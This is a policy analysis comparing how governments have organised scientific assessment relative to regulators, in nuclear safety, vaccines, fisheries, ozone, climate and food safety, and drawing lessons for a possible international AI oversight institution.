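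The main difficulty for AI is that secret training runs leave no trace in the air, as emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals do. Independent researchers could look for large data centres in satellite images or track sales of chips and electricity. They can also test any model that is open to the public, but they can't detect a dangerous model that a company uses only internally. An AI treaty would therefore need inspectors with legal access more than the ozone treaty does.

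### A climate panel outside the climate treaty

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is separate from the negotiations that use its work. Governments set it up in 1988, before they began negotiating the 1992 climate convention, and it answers to its own plenary of governments rather than to the treaty's conference. Lead authors draft its reports, which then go through two rounds of review. Thousands of experts from more than 130 countries have contributed. Governments examine the summary for policymakers in detail before its release.

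The IPCC is formally separate from its treaty, yet governments check its summary, while the ozone panels have more freedom even though they formally serve their treaty's members. Andresen and colleagues explain this by the level of conflict, since governments that disagree about a problem want more control over what scientists say about it. Some critics think this control compromises the IPCC's independence. But governments can't easily dismiss a summary that their own officials have approved, and most analysts, according to Andresen and colleagues, believe that government control has made the panel more legitimate and relevant.

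The bigger difference is that an IPCC report does not trigger any procedure that can tighten a country's limit without its consent. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target. When Andresen and colleagues wrote, emissions had kept rising since 1992, but they think the record would have been even worse without the IPCC.

The ozone regime's structure would probably not have worked for climate change. Cutting emissions affects energy, trade and development in almost every country, and governments would probably have refused to join a treaty that let a majority tighten their limits. If they had joined, they might have left at the first adjustment that hurt them. AI is closer to climate change than to ozone, because some governments see a safety problem and others see a race for economic and military power.

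### Fisheries bodies

Regional fisheries management organisations are the nearest thing to a natural sample, because they are international, do similar work, and number more than a dozen. Their members set catch limits for fish on the high seas, the waters beyond any country's jurisdiction. Each organisation generally has a scientific committee to guide those limits, according to ECO Magazine's *Analysis Finds High Seas Fisheries Management Falls Short of Mandates*.

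Cullis-Suzuki and Pauly (2010), in *Failing the high seas*, scored all 18 organisations then in existence. They first compared each one's written rules with 26 criteria for good practice, and the average score was 57%. They then scored 48 fish stocks managed by 14 of the organisations. A stock got full marks if it was still large enough and boats were not catching too much of it, and no marks if it failed on both counts. The average was 49%, and two-thirds of the stocks were depleted or overfished.

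Cullis-Suzuki and Pauly concluded that the two sets of scores had no connection, but their data are too weak to establish that. The correlation was 0.45, which is not statistically significant with 14 bodies. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.8, so good rules might do nothing or might help a lot. The estimate also depends heavily on the southern bluefin tuna commission, which scored zero on the only stock it manages. Without it, the correlation drops to 0.24. Nearly all the bodies had similar scores for science, which varied less than any other criterion, so the study can't show whether good scientific arrangements help. This limits its use in designing an AI body.

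Gabrielle Carmine and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2025 with 100 questions and 16 organisations. The average score was 45.5 out of 100, according to Mongabay's *Study finds more laggards than leaders among high seas fisheries managers* (2025), and an average of 56% of the targeted stocks were overexploited or had collapsed. Again, the overall score did not correlate significantly with the state of the fish. But the team used stock data from 2018 and rules as they stood at the end of 2021, so some of the rules may have been adopted after the stock data were collected.

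Five individual practices did correlate with healthier stocks, including cutting the permitted catch after overfishing and banning the transfer of fish between ships at sea. Testing 100 practices at the usual 5% threshold would produce about five such findings by chance, so these need confirmation. The findings are plausible, though, because the practices restrict what boats may do. Mongabay also reports that people from the fishing industry attend meetings as members of national delegations, while conservationists are often limited to observing without a vote. Keeping scientific staff at a distance from industry does not prevent the industry from exerting influence through member states.

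Some of the bodies employ scientists, some rely on scientists from member countries, and some get their assessments from a separate organisation. Cullis-Suzuki and Pauly scored the bodies without sorting them this way, but their scores allow a rough comparison of six.

| Fisheries body | Who assesses the fish | Stocks scored | Score for stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission | Its own staff | 3 | 33% |
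| International Pacific Halibut Commission | Its own staff | 1 | 33% |
| Atlantic tuna commission (ICCAT) | Members' scientists | 8 | 38% |
| Indian Ocean Tuna Commission | Members' scientists | 3 | 78% |
| North East Atlantic Fisheries Commission | A separate scientific organisation | 6 | 72% |
| Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission | A separate scientific organisation | 4 | 67% |

The bodies with their own scientists score worst, and those that use a separate organisation score fairly well. This is weak evidence, because the halibut commission's score rests on a single stock and the Western and Central Pacific commission, which dates only from 2004, had had little time to affect its fish. Still, the table suggests that employing scientists is not enough to protect a stock.

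The history of Atlantic bluefin tuna supports the same conclusion. In the 2000s ICCAT's scientific committee advised much lower catches in the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean, but the members repeatedly set quotas well above that advice. Around 2010, when governments were considering a ban on international trade in bluefin, the members cut the quotas to the level the scientists recommended, and the stock has since recovered strongly. The committee was made up of members' scientists throughout, but the threat of a trade ban gave the members a stronger reason to follow its advice.

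### Governments do not choose structures at random

In all these comparisons, agencies with different structures may also differ in other respects, because nobody assigns structures at random, as researchers assign drugs in a medical trial. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015) points out that an agency's design often comes out of a political process whose participants may care little about how the policy will work.

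A small example shows how misleading the result can be. Suppose half of all fields are hard to regulate and half are easy. Every agency in a hard field scores 40 and every agency in an easy field scores 60, whatever its structure. Governments combine functions in 80% of the hard fields, because the work there needs close coordination, and in 20% of the easy ones. The combined agencies then average

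0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 60 = 44

and the separate ones average 56. The gap is 12 points, larger than the one Carrigan found, although structure has no effect at all in the example. Carrigan's comparison of agencies within the same department reduces this problem but can't remove it, because a department can have both hard and easy jobs.

The bias can also favor combined agencies if governments break up the ones that fail, because only the survivors are then compared. Carrigan makes this point about the federal scores and suggests that mixing functions may do more harm than estimated. Politicians may even design an agency to be slow, because a slow agency is easier to control.

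Because of selection effects, comparisons among treaties probably make strong scientific arrangements look more effective than they are. Governments gave the ozone panels more freedom because they disagreed less about ozone, and this also made it easier to act on the panels' advice. Setting up similar panels under an AI treaty would not create the same agreement among governments.

An agency's formal structure may also differ from how it works in practice. Carrigan and Poole found that the distance between offices, the mix of professions and how much divisions share systems can reinforce or undo what the law intended. The Minerals Management Service was a single agency on paper, but its revenue and offshore staff behaved like separate organisations. Researchers who code it simply as "combined" miss this, and they can discover it only by following particular agencies over time.

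## Agencies before and after a split or a merger

Comparing one agency before and after a reorganisation avoids some of the problems of comparing different agencies, because the hazard, the country and many of the staff stay the same. The US government moved its vaccine regulators from a research institute to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1972, and Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. Japan's nuclear regulator absorbed its technical support organisation in 2014. France merged its nuclear regulator with a research institute in 2025.

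All four reorganisations ended with scientists working inside a regulator, so none of them shows what happens when a government takes research away from a regulator. They also don't show that integrated agencies work better, since Germany and other countries have kept separate support organisations.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave the Atomic Energy Commission the tasks of encouraging nuclear power and regulating its safety, according to the *History* published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the regulation. The Atomic Energy Commission tried to protect the public without imposing requirements that would hold back a new industry. It paid for reactor safety research through the division that developed reactors, so the licensing staff had to ask the developers for experiments. The division's head, Milton Shaw, cared most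 about a new type of reactor, the breeder, and gave less priority to safety questions about the water-cooled plants that electricity companies were already ordering.

One such question was whether emergency cooling would work. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to pump in more before the fuel's metal casing overheats. By the late 1960s companies were building reactors so large that a molten core might break through the structure around it. Safety therefore depended heavily on emergency cooling, but nobody had tested such a system at full scale.

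In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers at the commission's test site in Idaho simulated a broken pipe with an electrically heated vessel about nine inches across. Steam pressure kept the emergency water away from the core, and around 90% of the water left through the break. The result surprised people who had relied on computer models and gave them a good reason to doubt those models, though the apparatus was too small and simple to show that a real plant would fail.

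In June 1971 the commission issued interim criteria that required companies to show by calculation that the casing would stay below 2,300°F (1,260°C) in such an accident. Critics led by the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that nobody had confirmed that the calculations were right, and the commission held a public hearing from January 1972 to July 1973. The NRC later attributed the hearing partly to similar doubts raised by the design and construction of LOFT, a larger test reactor in Idaho.

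The commission's own laboratories supplied some of the critics' best evidence. Specialists from Oak Ridge and Idaho testified that they doubted the criteria or the models behind them, in some cases only under cross-examination. Their doubts had had little effect until then because the licensing staff did not control their work, and the division that did had an interest in protecting its reactor programme.

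In 1973 the commission took safety research away from its reactor development division. That December it adopted stricter criteria, lowering the limit to 2,200°F (1,204°C) and tightening the rules for the calculation. In September 1974 a respected Idaho specialist publicly resigned and made serious allegations against the commission. Despite the commission's changes, Congress still abolished it the next month through the Energy Reorganization Act. The act gave development and promotion to a new energy research agency, and licensing and inspection to the NRC, which opened in January 1975.

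The act also gave the NRC its own research office. Congress separated regulation from promotion and tied research to regulation more closely than before.

The split deserves little credit for the stricter cooling criteria, because the old commission had adopted them ten months earlier. The public hearing, where outsiders could question government scientists under oath, probably did more. Congress also had other motives for the split. After the 1973 oil crisis, politicians wanted an agency for energy research of every kind. The act did change who chose the experiments, but most of the licensing staff moved to the NRC, and after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 a presidential commission still found traces of the old promotional attitude there.

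### Confirmatory research in practice

Emergency cooling also shows how confirmatory research works. A company calculates how hot the casing would get in an accident and submits the result with its application. The regulator's researchers build their own computer model, use it to predict the outcome of an experiment, and compare the prediction with the measurements. If the casing gets hotter than predicted, the model has left something out and the regulator can demand a larger safety margin. If it stays cooler, the rule may be stricter than necessary.

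LOFT supplied many of the measurements. It had a real nuclear core that produced 50 megawatts of heat, about a sixtieth as much as a large commercial reactor. In its first nuclear test of a broken pipe, in December 1978, the emergency water reached the core and the casing stayed cooler than the models had predicted. Results like this helped persuade the NRC in 1988 to accept more realistic calculations, as long as companies accounted for the uncertainty. Research can therefore lead a regulator to loosen its rules as well as tighten them, which gives companies some reason to want the research done well.

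One common way to account for the uncertainty uses the same arithmetic as the 3/*n* limit on an AI model's failure rate. Engineers vary the uncertain inputs at random, run the computer model *n* times and take the highest temperature. The chance that all *n* results fall below the 95th percentile of possible results is

0.95ⁿ

which drops below 5% when *n* reaches 59. If the highest of 59 results is under 2,200°F, the engineers can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the possible results are under it too.

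But these are only the results the model can produce. If the model omits the steam that kept water away from the core in Idaho, another 59,000 runs will not reveal the mistake, but one experiment might. Repeating an AI evaluation has the same weakness if the test does not resemble real use.

The NRC funds much of this work at national laboratories that belong to the Department of Energy, which also develops reactors, and does little of it in its own laboratories. The NRC's independence comes from choosing the questions and controlling the money rather than from owning the equipment. An AI institution could work similarly, with rented computing power and staff from national institutes, but it would have to make sure the supplier had no stake in the answer.

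### Weak vaccine from a research institute

The vaccine regulators, by contrast, started out in a single unit that did both research and regulation. This unit, the Division of Biologics Standards, was part of the National Institutes of Health, the US government's main medical research organisation. Its scientists studied vaccines, set standards for them, licensed manufacturers and decided whether each batch, or *lot*, could go on sale.

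Manufacturers had to test the potency of each lot of influenza vaccine against a reference vaccine from the division, which repeated some of the tests. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked at 221 lots that the division had released between 1966 and 1968. Its 1972 report, *Problems Involving The Effectiveness Of Vaccines*, found that 130 of the lots, or 59%, were below standard.

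The division had the evidence in its own files. The manufacturers' results alone showed that 115 lots were too weak, but the division's laboratory staff had recorded 82 of these as satisfactory. The other 15 lots had passed the manufacturers' tests but failed the division's. In September 1967, for example, the division released a lot whose three strains measured 100%, 171% and 149% of the reference in the manufacturer's tests, but 0.8%, 15% and 12% in the division's own.

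A 1962 instruction partly explains this. Staff were to use the division's tests only to check whether manufacturers could do the test properly, not to release or reject a lot. A bad result in the division's confirmatory research therefore did not stop a lot from being released, even though its scientists and decision-makers were very close together.

The scientists also distrusted the test. A laboratory injected one group of mice with the manufacturer's vaccine and another with the reference vaccine, then gave both groups the virus and compared how well they were protected. The results varied widely. For one lot in January 1966, the manufacturer measured one strain at 19% of the reference and the other five at 100% or more. The division measured the first strain at over 300% and three of the others at under 20%. GAO's figures for the 78 lots that both sides tested show how often they disagreed.

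| | Division's test: strong enough | Division's test: too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's test: strong enough | 34 | 15 |
| Manufacturer's test: too weak | 7 | 22 |

The two sides agreed on 56 lots, or 72%. Given their pass rates, they would have agreed on about 51% by chance, so the test was informative but noisy. The official in charge of potency testing told GAO that, for this reason, the division had not applied its standards strictly in 1967 and 1968.

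This defence is only partly convincing. Late in 1968 the division switched to a more reliable test. Its scientists used it to retest 55 of the lots that had looked too weak, and 48 failed again. They did some of this testing after release, so the vaccine may have weakened in the meantime, but most of the lots had probably been poor all along. The same official had warned the division's director in July 1968 against allowing the sale of "poor influenza vaccines for another season".

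GAO found a second problem that had more to do with the division's place in government. The director himself said that most doctors did not consider 75 of the 263 licensed products effective. Government lawyers thought the law already allowed the division to require effectiveness, if it received the formal authority. The director disagreed, and he wrote in 1969 that he was reluctant to request the authority because it would help people who wanted to merge the division with the FDA. The head of an independent research unit can evidently put the unit's independence ahead of a power that would protect the public.

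The merger that he feared came in 1972, when the division became the FDA's Bureau of Biologics. The release of weak vaccine seems to have stopped before then. GAO found no sign of it in 1969 or 1970, when manufacturers submitted only one weak lot. The new test may help explain why there were so few, and so may a lower standard, since the division required 100% of the reference potency in 1967 but only 75% in 1969. GAO proposed rewriting the instructions so that a failed test by either side would block a lot, which the division could have done without moving to the FDA.

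The bureau's record after its move to the FDA is mixed. In 1977 GAO found that all the swine flu vaccine it reviewed had ultimately met the FDA's standards for potency and safety, though testing in that programme was unusually extensive. GAO's *Answers to Questions on Selected FDA Bureau of Biologics' Regulation Activities* (1980) concluded that, eight years after the move, a weak scientific understanding of vaccines and allergy products still limited the bureau.

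The scientists kept their laboratories through the move and several later reorganisations. Since 1987 they have belonged to the Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research, where many of them both run experiments and review companies' applications. Sena (2014) reported in *FDA Develops Alternative Assay to Increase Availability of Influenza Vaccines* that FDA scientists had invented a potency test that could speed up vaccine release in a pandemic. A regulator that depended on manufacturers for its tests would have had to wait for one of them to invent one.

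The government kept research and review together and changed only the organisation around them. A research institute mostly rewards discoveries, while a regulator also has to defend its decisions in court. It is plausible that the move made the scientists take their own limits more seriously, but the vaccine figures can't confirm this because they had improved beforehand. The instruction of 1962 is probably the more useful lesson for an AI institution, since researchers and officials who work closely together still need a rule on what follows from a failed test.

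### Japan absorbs its experts

Before the Fukushima accident of March 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A separate body, the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES), had inspected plants and analysed their safety since 2003. In *Japan's Nuclear Safety Governance after Fukushima*, Katsuta and Suzuki (2020) consider the failure of this regulatory system one of the main causes of the accident.

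The reform began in 2012, when Japan created an independent Nuclear Regulation Authority. One purpose of its founding act, according to the authority's published translation (Nuclear Regulation Authority, 2012), was to solve the problems that arise when a single organisation both promotes and regulates nuclear energy. Americans had complained of the same conflict in the Atomic Energy Commission. The act did not treat research as a conflict of interest, and on 1 March 2014 the new regulator absorbed JNES.

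The main reason for the second step was a shortage of people who knew how reactors work. The Japan Times' *Bill to bolster NRA moves forward* (2013) reported that the merger would roughly double the regulator's staff, to about 1,000. Many JNES employees had worked for companies that build nuclear plants and understood how the plants were designed and operated. The Japan Times' *NRA adds 384 staff from defunct agency* (2014) reported that when 384 JNES employees joined, the regulator's chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, said the accident had taught the country how much expertise mattered.

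The regulator also needed the new staff quickly. World Nuclear News' *More manpower for Japanese regulator* reported that companies had applied to restart 17 of Japan's 48 idle reactors, and that some of the most experienced newcomers would mentor the existing staff.

These gains had drawbacks. Engineers who used to work for manufacturers know where to look for problems, but they may also share their former employers' assumptions. More than half of the JNES staff were 50 or older, so many of the experts who arrived in 2014 would retire within about fifteen years, and a merger doesn't train replacements. An AI institution that took over national institutes' staff could face a similar problem sooner, since their knowledge goes out of date faster and companies would be competing to hire them.

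Foreign regulators on an IAEA mission reviewed the Japanese authority in January 2016. They praised its independence and openness but advised it to recruit more experienced staff and build their skills through training and research. The merger nearly two years earlier was supposed to supply those skills. The review covered the whole regulator, and nobody seems to have published an evaluation of the merger itself.

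In November 2024, Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. Its in-house scientists are only one possible reason it was willing to refuse. It had also become independent in 2012 and adopted much stricter standards in 2013.

### France merges its regulator with its research institute

Many people regarded France as a model of separation between regulation and research. The Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN), an independent regulator since 2006, made the decisions. The Institut de radioprotection et de sûreté nucléaire (IRSN) did research and gave ASN technical advice, in 200 to 300 formal opinions a year. Unlike Japan, France had suffered no accident. The government wanted to build new reactors, and the title of the law that merged ASN and IRSN presents this as a response to the revival of the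 nuclear industry.

The government announced the plan in February 2023. The Intersyndicale de l'IRSN (2023), which represents the institute's unions, protested that the government had consulted neither the institute nor parliament, and called the decision a political "hold-up". In March deputies rejected the plan, complaining that the government was unprepared. The government revived it on 19 July (Sgen-CFDT, *Motion Intersyndicale au CNESER du 22/11/2023*, 2023). The Assembly approved a bill in March 2024, and the law of 21 May 2024 created the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection (ASNR), which opened on 1 January 2025.

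Supporters hoped that one agency would use scarce specialists better, decide more smoothly and speak with one voice in an emergency. Pierre-Marie Abadie, ASNR's president, argued before parliament's office for science and technology (OPECST, *Compte rendu n° 201*, 2025) that experts and the staff who prepare decisions are engineers with the same technical skills, and that separate units might stop talking to each other except through formal procedures. Some specialities, such as the study of human error and organisation, had too few people to divide up.

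Opponents of the merger thought the separation between the two bodies had been useful. CGT's *Annexe sur le projet de fusion ASN avec l'IRSN*, a union paper, argues that whoever makes a decision should not control the risk assessment that precedes it. Maxime Laisney, a deputy, told the same hearing that companies might speak less openly to an official handling their case than to an outside expert. Stéphanie Guénot Bresson, one of ASNR's five commissioners, replied that the companies did not seem at all worried and that officials had always attended the main technical meetings. Her reply offers some reassurance, but companies that planned to be less candid would be unlikely to tell their regulator.

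The law merging the two staffs requires ASNR to distinguish the person responsible for an expert assessment from the people responsible for the resulting decision, according to the version of the bill published by the Assemblée nationale. Under the agency's internal rules, one person leads the assessment for each file and another coordinates the preparation of the decision. They discuss the request and exchange information throughout. But the same engineer can be the expert on one file and prepare the decision on the next.

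Laisney doubted that people could keep switching between two professional cultures and wanted separate units with separate chains of command, but Abadie refused. They disagreed about what makes experts independent. A rule for each file can work if the main danger is that an official rewrites a particular finding, but it can't stop experts from holding back because they will need the same manager's approval for their next promotion.

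The timing of publication is also disputed. ASNR intends to publish its expert opinions, in principle at the same time as the related decision. Readers can then check whether the decision followed the advice, but they usually see the advice too late to influence the decision. Several members of parliament asked for a fixed deadline, especially for opinions that lead to no decision. Abadie left the timing to internal procedures.

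ASNR separates penalties from research and inspection more strictly. According to its *Les acteurs du contrôle de la sûreté nucléaire et de la radioprotection* (2026), a committee of four senior judges decides on fines after the commissioners refer a case to it. Scientists and inspectors have no vote. An international AI institution could copy this arrangement whatever it did with its laboratory.

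### The first two years of ASNR

The merger did not cause an obvious exodus of staff. Parliament had expected about 1,600 employees from the institute and 500 officials from the regulator. At the end of 2025 ASNR had 2,126 staff: 1,607 on private-law contracts, 495 public officials and 24 people on loan from other organisations. The agency could still have lost experienced people and replaced them with beginners, which these totals would not show.

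The merger cost money. Abadie told the January 2025 hearing that the new agency, ASNR, needed about €20 million more in its basic budget, plus €15.7 million for pay rises. Parliament had not yet passed a national budget, and the temporary rules did not carry over some taxes that had funded the institute. ASNR could pay salaries but was short of money for running costs. A research organisation that loses its own income in a merger has to compete for money with the regulator's other work.

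Several safeguards for the merger came only after it took effect. The ethics committee, which advises on conflicts of interest, first met on 11 December 2025, more than eleven months after ASNR opened. The agency appointed its scientific council in May 2026. It did not settle the organisation of its technical departments until July 2026, in ASNR's *Décision n° 2026-DC-051* (2026).

That decision is a compromise between Abadie's position and the critics'. Experts and the staff who handle applications often work in the same department. The transport service, for instance, has one office that regulates shipments of radioactive material and another that assesses their safety. But a technical director is responsible for the content of all expert assessments, while deputy directors-general and a chief inspector are responsible for inspections and decisions. A scientific director oversees research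 policy. All of them answer to the same director-general, who still settles any dispute between them.

Human-factors specialists now work in both the power reactor department and the expertise department, even though Abadie had argued against dividing staff because there were so few of these specialists. The practical need for separation may have been greater than the agency expected, or the drawbacks smaller.

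Nobody has yet published an independent evaluation of whether the merger made French reactors safer or decisions better. The assessments so far have mostly dealt with whether the agency is up and running:

- ASNR owed parliament two reports by July 2025, one on its resources and one on carrying out the reform, according to OPECST.
- In February 2026 the Assemblée nationale (2026) counted 16 of the law's 17 implementing measures in force.
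- In March 2026 ASNR's commissioners called the agency fully operational in its annual report.
- In the same report, Gupta (2026), in *2025, une première année de fonctionnement décisive au service de nos missions*, was more candid about the unfinished work.

Olivier Gupta, ASNR's director-general, wrote that the merger had greatly increased the workload of the support departments and that the agency was still combining two computer systems. He also wrote that ASNR has to stay impartial, but specialists are so rare that it wants them to be able to move between the agency and the companies it oversees. ASNR owes parliament a second report on the reform in 2026, and foreign regulators will carry out the first significant outside review of the agency in 2027.

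ASNR has more than 2,000 staff but still seeks some technical advice from outside. In October 2026 it invited independent firms to bid to examine an environmental impact study that the electricity company EDF had produced for two reactors planned at its Gravelines site (La Lettre, *L'ASNR cherche un appui technique sur le dossier des EPR2 de Gravelines*, 2026). Buying an outside opinion may be sensible when the work is unusual or the agency is busy, and it also restores a little of the separation between regulator and technical experts that the merger removed.

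### What a before-and-after comparison can miss

The French review in 2027 will run into a problem that affects all four cases. Serious accidents are so rare that their absence says very little about a regulator. France has 57 power reactors. Suppose that each has a one in 10,000 chance of severe core damage per year. The chance of ten years without such an accident is then

e^(−57 × 10 × 0.0001) ≈ 94%

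If the merger made the regulator so much worse that the risk doubled, the chance of ten quiet years would still be about 89%, almost as high as if the regulator had stayed as good as before.

Smaller failures are more common and easier to count, but the timing of a reform can make the counts misleading. Governments tend to reorganise an agency after an especially bad year. Suppose that 10% of vaccine lots fail in an average year, and the rate varies by chance. If the government reorganises the agency after a year with 15%, the rate will probably fall back towards 10% the next year even if the reform has no effect. An evaluator who compared only those two years could wrongly credit the reform with cutting failures by a third.

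Reforms also tend to coincide with other changes. Japan's regulator gained independence, stricter standards and several hundred experts within two years, so comparing Japan before and after cannot show which of these mattered most. In France the merger coincides with plans for new reactors, so if decisions take longer, the cause could be poor organisation or a heavier workload.

A comparison agency can help with this. If *T* is the average time to review an application, the effect of a merger is roughly

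(*T* after − *T* before) at the merged agency − (*T* after − *T* before) at a similar agency that did not merge

If reviews lengthened from 12 months to 15 at the merged agency, and from 12 to 16 at another agency that faced the same surge in applications, the merger would seem to have saved a month per review. This comparison is valid only if both agencies would have followed the same trend without the merger. Few countries have a nuclear industry like France's, and almost none of those are reviving it at the same pace. Faster reviews can also be worse, so evaluators would want to know how often decisions departed from the experts' advice, and why.

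Reformers would need to start recording these things before making any changes. A new international AI institution would have no earlier period to measure, but its members could record how long their national institutes take to test a model and how often governments act on the results. They could also start with one arrangement for some kinds of model and another for the rest, which would give them a comparison that none of these four reforms provided.

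## Scientific assessors kept apart from rule-makers

The reforms in the United States, Japan and France all left scientists inside a regulator. Other governments have kept scientists outside the regulator, often after officials seemed to have distorted evidence to suit a decision. Most of these scientists assess evidence rather than run experiments, so their record is more useful for deciding who should judge the science in an AI institution than who should run its laboratory.

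### The Red Book

During the 1970s, critics accused American regulators of exaggerating the risks of chemicals they wanted to restrict and playing down the risks of others. One bill in Congress would have sent disputed scientific questions to a National Science Council, whose 15 full-time members would have had 90 days to reach a decision binding on regulators. An industry group preferred a part-time panel whose findings regulators could rebut. Congress ordered a study. In the resulting report, the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), which specialists call the Red Book, a committee of 14 experts advised against a separate institution.

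The committee distinguished two tasks. *Risk assessment* means estimating how much harm a substance may do to people's health. *Risk management* means deciding what to do about it, taking cost, feasibility and politics into account.

*Organizational Arrangements for Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the National Academies' book, gives evidence for and against separating assessors from rule-makers. In support of separation, it reports that in 1979 the FDA announced it was considering action against nitrite, a meat preservative, before its own food scientists had evaluated the crucial toxicity data. But the FDA had also once let three independent scientists judge a dispute over the sweetener aspartame, and that went badly too. The parties argued at length about who should sit on the board, the process took more than a year, and the head of the FDA then rejected the board's conclusion that the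 agency should not approve aspartame.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried functional separation. Its Carcinogen Assessment Group worked in the research office, away from the officials who wrote rules, and assessed about 150 chemicals in six years. The EPA's toxic substances office did not use the group, apparently in part because the group's work took too long.

The committee concluded from such cases that no single structure produced better assessments. It also found no clear sign that policy influenced the science less when assessors were more separate from rule-makers.

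Its main argument would hold even without these cases. Scientists have to make policy choices during an assessment, wherever they work. Suppose that a dose of 100 units gives cancer to an extra 10% of rats, and that people receive 0.1 units. If the risk is proportional to the dose, the extra risk to people is 1 in 10,000. If it rises with the square of the dose, it is 1 in 10 million, and if there is a safe threshold, it may be zero. The rat data often can't settle which of these is right, so somebody has to decide how cautious to be. Assessors who move to a new institution still have to make that choice, and the new institution has to answer for it politically. AI evaluators make the same kind of choice when they extrapolate from a laboratory test to millions of users.

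Separation also had practical drawbacks. Outside assessors caused delays and worked on substances that the regulators had no plans to regulate. The committee accepted that a regulator might lose the staff who can understand an assessment, though it had not seen this happen.

The book's final chapter, the National Academies' *Recommendations*, calls for better procedures instead. Before deciding whether to regulate, an agency should write a full risk assessment that shows which parts rest on science and which on policy. Common guidelines should cover recurring choices, such as how to extrapolate from high doses to low ones. An independent panel should review the assessment before the agency announces its plans, because agencies are less open to criticism once they have committed themselves in public. The agency would not have to follow the panel's view, but it would have to discuss any important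 criticism. These procedures do not require even functional separation, since one office could both assess risks and decide on regulation if it kept the two steps distinct in writing.

The advice is sensible, but little evidence supports it. The committee looked only at American agencies, had no accepted criteria for comparing them, and relied heavily on its members' experience. The outside assessors it reviewed included committees of the National Research Council, so it was partly judging its own parent organisation.

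### Food safety in Europe after BSE

European governments chose to separate the scientific assessment of food safety from rule-making. In March 1996, after years of assuring people that beef was safe, the British government announced that BSE, or mad cow disease, had probably caused a fatal brain disease in people. A European Parliament inquiry then accused the European Commission, the EU's executive, of putting the beef market before public health. The Commission published a reform plan in 2000, and the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002) created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA).

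EFSA assesses risks but cannot approve or ban anything. When a company wants to sell a new food additive, the Commission asks EFSA for an opinion. A panel of outside scientists reviews the company's studies and any others it can find, and EFSA publishes the result. The Commission then drafts a decision, and representatives of the member states usually vote on it. They may consider things that EFSA does not, such as cost, and may be more cautious than the scientists. According to Food Safety News' *Risk assessment vs risk management* (2014), the separation was meant to make the distinction between science and politics clear. But European Union law also requires EFSA, the Commission and the member states to cooperate so that assessments, decisions and public statements are coherent.

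It is hard to tell whether the separation restored trust. In a 2019 EU-wide survey, 58% of people said they trusted EU institutions for information about food risks, compared with 82% for scientists and 36% for the food industry. The 58% figure covers EU institutions in general, so it can't show what EFSA contributed to that trust.

EFSA's independence from politicians did not settle doubts about its ties to industry. In May 2012 the chair of its management board resigned to take a post at ILSI, a research organisation funded by food companies. The European Parliament postponed its approval of EFSA's accounts that month, partly because of concern about conflicts of interest. The shortage of AI experts would make such conflicts hard to avoid in an AI assessment body too.

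The European Commission's *The REFIT Evaluation of the General Food Law* found that lengthy authorisation procedures were slowing some products' entry to the market. Handing a file from one institution to another presumably causes some of the delay, but so do incomplete applications and requests for more data.

### International food standards

The closest international parallel is the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and World Health Organization (WHO) set up in 1963 to write food standards. It has nearly 190 members, and government delegates make its decisions. The science comes from joint FAO/WHO expert committees, one for additives and another for pesticide residues, whose members serve as individuals, not as government representatives. An AI treaty on this model would have sister bodies, with scientific assessment and rule-making kept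 separate.

For an additive, the experts typically look for the highest daily dose that does no harm to animals and divide it by a safety factor, usually 100. For aspartame, the dose was 4,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so the acceptable daily intake is

4,000 / 100 = 40 milligrams per kilogram

The delegates then decide how much of the additive each type of food may contain. They don't recalculate the 40, so the scientists have considerable real authority.

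Codex standards are voluntary, but since 1995 World Trade Organization rules have given countries a reason to follow them. A country's food safety measures are presumed lawful if they conform to Codex standards, while a country with stricter rules may have to defend them with scientific evidence.

A dispute over ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs leaner, showed what was at stake. The expert committee on additives proposed residue limits that it considered safe. The European Union and China opposed any limit, since adopting one would imply that the drug was acceptable. After years of deadlock, Codex adopted the limits in July 2012 by 69 votes to 67. EFSA had criticised the expert committee for relying on a human study with only six volunteers, and the European Union kept its ban.

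Governments fought over the decision without rewriting the experts' assessment, so separation worked in that respect, but it did not make the losing side accept the result. If AI standards came to determine which models a country could export, votes this close would be likely, and a standard that nearly half the members reject is hard to enforce.

### Conflicting verdicts on glyphosate and aspartame

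Separate assessors can also disagree with each other. The WHO's cancer agency, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), works independently of both EFSA and the joint expert committees. Between 2015 and 2023, these bodies reached seemingly conflicting conclusions on aspartame and on glyphosate, a widely used weedkiller.

| Substance | Body | Date | What it judged | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
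| Glyphosate | IARC | March 2015 | Whether it can cause cancer | Probably |
| Glyphosate | EFSA | November 2015 | Whether it can cause cancer, and safe intake | Unlikely to cause cancer |
| Glyphosate | FAO/WHO experts on pesticides | May 2016 | Cancer risk from food | Unlikely |
| Aspartame | IARC | July 2023 | Whether it can cause cancer | Possibly |
| Aspartame | FAO/WHO experts on additives | July 2023 | Safe intake | Up to 40 mg/kg a day, as before |

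Part of the explanation is the difference between *hazard* and *risk*. A hazard is something that can cause harm at some dose. The risk is the chance that it will harm people at the doses they receive. IARC classifies hazards by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer, not by how much cancer they cause. Its top category therefore includes both tobacco smoke and processed meat.

Suppose scientists are certain that substance A causes cancer, but at ordinary exposure it adds only 1 case per 10 million people. The evidence on substance B is weaker, and they see a 10% chance that it adds 1,000 cases per million. A classification by strength of evidence ranks A above B, while a ranking by expected cases puts B first, with 100 per million, a thousand times as many as A. Both rankings are correct, but only the ranking by expected cases helps someone decide which substance to avoid.

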